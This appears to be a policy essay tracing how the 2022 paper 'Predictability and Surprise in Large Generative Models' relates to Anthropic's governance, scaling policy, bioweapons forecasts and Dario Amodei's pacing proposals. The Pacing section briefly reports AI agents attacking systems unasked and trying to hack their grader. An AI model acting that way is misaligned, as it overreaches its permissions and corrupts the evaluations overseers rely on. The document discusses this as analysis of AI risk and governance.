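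Later that month the company filed to sell shares to the public. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that this share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

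These terms protect Anthropic from investors who might press it to release a model too early. They do less to bring in the "broader set of stakeholders" that the paper called for, because much of the power that investors lose goes to the founders, including Dario Amodei. The trust's control of the board also lets Anthropic avoid some outside oversight. It exempts the company from a Nasdaq rule that requires an independent nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee.

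It is also unclear how secure the trust is. Anthropic designed it so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. As loops notes, the trust agreement is not public.

Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, but the four in office at the time of the filing were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Their main power is over who sits on the board, so they could punish a reckless release by replacing directors but could not easily stop one that was days away.

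### Better tests and the study of jumps

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" called for more public tools for evaluating models. Fixed tests measure abilities that researchers already know about, so the paper emphasised tools that search for new abilities by trying very many prompts. It asked funders to support people who build evaluations and people who criticise them. Its examples of existing tools included EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness and BIG-bench, the task collection that Schaeffer and colleagues later used to argue against the idea of sudden jumps in ability.

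Governments have since begun testing AI models. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. The British institute publicly released its evaluation software, Inspect, in 2024, and both institutes have tested models before release by agreement with the developers. The idea of government oversight also predates the 2022 paper, which cites Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's 2021 argument that governments should monitor AI development.

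Tools that run known tests have advanced further than tools that discover unknown abilities. Even an automated search requires someone to decide first what counts as a discovery, as does Anthropic's method for forecasting rare replies.

"Predictability and Surprise" also called for a systematic study of how often abrupt jumps occur, on what kinds of task, why, and whether anything gives warning of them. Later research has partly established how often they occur, but has found no general warning sign. The authors hoped that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, would help. Kaplan told the Senate in 2023 that this was "a very difficult problem" but probably a tractable one, and that researchers understood some mechanisms, such as those behind memorisation and copying.

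Kaplan also described an approach in which Anthropic would deliberately train traits such as deception into models too small to be dangerous, measure how the traits change with size, and use the results to anticipate their sudden appearance in large models. This could provide the missing warning sign, provided that a trait planted in a small model develops like one that a large model acquires by itself. However, "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" warned that studies of harm in small models may not reflect what happens in larger ones.

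### What the authors did not propose

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" used "hard regulation" to mean the final stage of a gradual process. Companies, academics, civil society and governments would first develop voluntary practices, which would later become standards and legislation. The paper cited the European Commission's draft AI law as a sign that legislators had already started. It urged developers to look for harms before release as good practice, and it wanted governments to monitor systems already in use. It did not propose a compulsory test before release or any government power to block a model. The memo for policymakers was vaguer, recommending "government interventions" without naming any.

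This restraint fits poorly with the paper's account of incentives. If money and prestige drive companies to release models they do not fully understand, a voluntary safeguard is most likely to fail when a rival is about to release first. The paper's description of the field suggests a reason for the restraint. Researchers had found many weaknesses in large models but had not yet turned their findings into repeatable standards, so a legislator who wanted to require a safety test in February 2022 would have had no accepted test to require. In December 2023, Kaplan still saw voluntary measures as a step toward regulation. He offered senators company policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, as a "prototype and test case" for later rules.

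## How has Amodei used the argument since?

Amodei has repeated the thesis of "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" in public since 2023, apparently without citing the paper. His written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 links to five other Anthropic papers, including the red-teaming study that Ganguli led, but does not mention this one. He also does not mention it in his speech at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November or in his long policy essay of June 2026.

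The paper probably didn't change his mind either. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he had formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. If the paper informed his later statements, it was only in the sense that he helped to frame it and went on making the same argument in similar words. The paper's abstract refers to both "predictable loss" and "unpredictable specific capabilities". At the summit Amodei called the general trend predictable but said it was "very difficult to predict when AI will acquire specific skills". He has changed the policies he bases on this premise more than the premise itself.

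### Mandatory tests

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, used the thesis's claim about predictability to tell senators how far ahead to plan. He roughly measured an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply power by about 6 to 20 a year, or 30 to 8,000 over two to three years. He concluded that Congress should make policy for the technology that would exist in two to three years.

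That forecast is about inputs. If better algorithms count the same as extra compute, the 2020 scaling law implies that loss would fall by about 16% to 36%. Nobody can tell from a figure like this whether a model will be able to help someone make a weapon.

Amodei based his case for testing on the half of the argument about unpredictability. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he said it was hard to detect all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, "which is what creates the risk". He asked Congress to require safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, with some done by third parties and government experts. The 2022 paper had not proposed compulsory tests. He also wanted more money for research on measurement, and proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, oversee the work. Amodei accepted that strict standards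 might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome".

He gave Patel the technical reasoning a few days later. He said that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures but specific abilities are not, and he repeated the paper's comparison with the weather. He also said that a model's probability of giving the right answer to a sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets the sum right. The paper doesn't make this point, but Schaeffer and colleagues made much the same one against the idea of sudden jumps.

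### If-then rules

At the British summit, Amodei asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost, and that regulators could not predict which model would. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which he had helped to draft, therefore relied on conditions instead of dates. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train a more powerful one until it had put certain safeguards in place. The company would test for those abilities at regular intervals of training compute to avoid creating them unknowingly.

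The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 would apply to models that were practically useful for causing a catastrophe with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

This kind of rule works even if nobody knows when an ability will arrive, but it doesn't help with a danger that nobody put on the list. Amodei has since conceded this. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a fixed list of requirements can use up 95% of a company's compliance effort on things that matter very little while leaving out some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic saw this happen with the RSP.

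Tests can also miss an ability that is on the list. In early 2025, Amodei admitted at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that developers don't truly know what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Researchers and governments can test beforehand, he said, but "there's no way to be sure". His remedy was to monitor how people use each model, hoping that early signs of a danger in one would prepare Anthropic for the next.

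That works if dangers grow gradually from model to model, but according to the 2022 paper, developers cannot count on this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). He agreed with Anthropic's judgment that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model fell short of the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

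Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds published, nonbinding goals and a risk report every three to six months. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the main change as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

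Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) also reported that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but even after testing them for specific abilities, the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. It therefore had trouble measuring what existing models could do, as well as forecasting what future ones would do.

### The bioweapons forecast

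Biology was the main source of this ambiguity and the subject of Amodei's boldest forecast. In July 2023 he told the Senate that AI could already supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack that is missing from textbooks and Google. He extrapolated from current systems and saw "a substantial risk" that those available in two to three years would supply all the missing knowledge unless developers added safeguards.

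This is a forecast of a specific ability, which his thesis says is hard to predict. He told Patel how he made the forecast. Anthropic had spent about six months with biosecurity experts, working through every step of an attack. Current models sometimes managed the difficult steps, older models did worse, and he extended the trend. When Patel compared this to a success rate that rises from one in a hundred to one in ten, Amodei agreed. The forecast therefore depends on gradual progress behind what looks like a sudden jump. That position is coherent, but it means that abilities are less surprising when a developer knows which steps to measure. Amodei was also less certain than his testimony may have sounded, and told Patel that the odds "could be 50-50".

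The forecast's two to three years would end between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards slightly earlier, in May 2025, but this doesn't show that the forecast came true, because Anthropic says it applies the safeguards as a precaution when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

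*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports one such trial, a randomized experiment with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no statistically significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the forecast, but only for the models at the start of the period and for people without training. It also does not rule out a modest benefit.

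Amodei's later statements suggest that the danger came more slowly than he had feared. In February 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still spoke of AI bioterrorism as a risk that had not yet emerged but might later that year. In June, a month before the three years were up, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity. By September Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but this was again a decision about safeguards, not a demonstration of the ability.

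One outcome cannot refute a forecast with roughly even odds, and the original warning was about models without safeguards. The warning was a reasonable basis for testing for the danger, but a poor one for a law that would take effect on a fixed date. Hacking was the first danger to alarm Amodei in practice. He had mentioned it in 2023 but ranked it below biology.

### Transparency first, then a power to block

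In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic did not press for stricter laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape control, but it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York.

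This account is hard to reconcile with his July 2023 testimony, in which he asked Congress to require that models pass tests. His reason for compulsory testing then was uncertainty about what models could do, which later became his reason for waiting. Both inferences are defensible, because the thesis alone doesn't establish whether legislators should worry more about missing a danger, which favors early tests, or about testing for the wrong things, which favors gathering more evidence first.

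Waiting is safe only if governments can act quickly once they have evidence. Some critics thought they could not, and that transparency was too slow a start. Amodei answered them in his February 2026 interview with Patel, saying that governments should begin with transparency and then act "very fast" on the risks that appeared, though he admitted that legislatures are not normally nimble. Four months later, he wrote that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

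In the same interview, Amodei said that the overall trend had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but he doubted that he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". This fits the paper's thesis well. But he advises Congress to plan two to three years ahead, and an error of a year or two is large over that period.

Amodei became convinced that transparency alone was no longer enough because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skills Anthropic had announced in April. In his June essay, he proposes that a qualified third party should test every model above a certain amount of training compute for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration,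 which certifies aircraft.

In 2023 Amodei suggested that tests might also cover bias, privacy and copyright. The later, shorter list makes it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons, but he has himself objected that fixed lists miss important risks.

### Pacing

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow AI development as well as test its products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons, and neither depends much on specific abilities being unpredictable.

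One is speed. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This is a problem for the half of the thesis about predictability, because a smooth trend is a good guide only while its causes stay the same, and Amodei reports that one has changed.

His other reason is misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The incident has some connection with the 2022 paper, which warned that nobody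 can foresee everything a model will do. But Amodei was worried about what the agents tended to do, and that worry would have been just as serious if all their skills had developed as predicted.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers could put the extra time from a pause to good use with today's models.

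His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. They could check both the training and the finished models. This partly answers the objection that a test before release may miss something, because evaluators who watch the training have more chances to notice it. The later steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and by mid-October it had given six people from the evaluation group METR such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

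*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The government's power to block would now extend to training and to a company's internal use of a model. This closes a gap in the June proposal, because a model can help build its successor without being released.

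For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This part of the pacing plan draws most on the older argument, since it gives people time to discover what a model can do before it is used to develop the next one. It also partly answers an objection Leicht (2026) had made twelve days earlier in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knew what "pacing" would mean in practice.

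Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group estimates that the 60- to 90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

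### The critics

Critics have long accused Amodei of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

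A leading company has something to gain from a slowdown, and a rich one can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. But some of Amodei's proposals would be costly for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite. The best answer to Karpf's question is that Amodei's motives matter less if somebody else writes and enforces the rules.

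Anthropic's lobbying gave the critics better evidence. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under discussion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would have required no licence for evaluators, let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and overridden some state laws. On evaluators, it fell short of the proposal Amodei had published in June, which called for the government to authorise and inspect them. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The principles Amodei published in November are closer to what the advocates wanted, with licensed evaluators and an administrative process for blocking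 models. They are still an outline, and the final text of a bill will be a better test of the company's intentions.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories include Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what the law should require, even if they can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved.

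The charge about safety pledges refers mainly to the promise to pause. The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published a long explanation of the new RSP, but never said outright in its announcement that it had dropped the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider its commitments broken. The if-then promise was Amodei's main answer to unpredictable abilities, and it gives little assurance if the company can rewrite it as its models approach a threshold. This damages Anthropic's credibility but also strengthens the case Amodei now makes for binding law.

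The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's November plan but wants to go further. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would have to wait for its benefits.

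Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.
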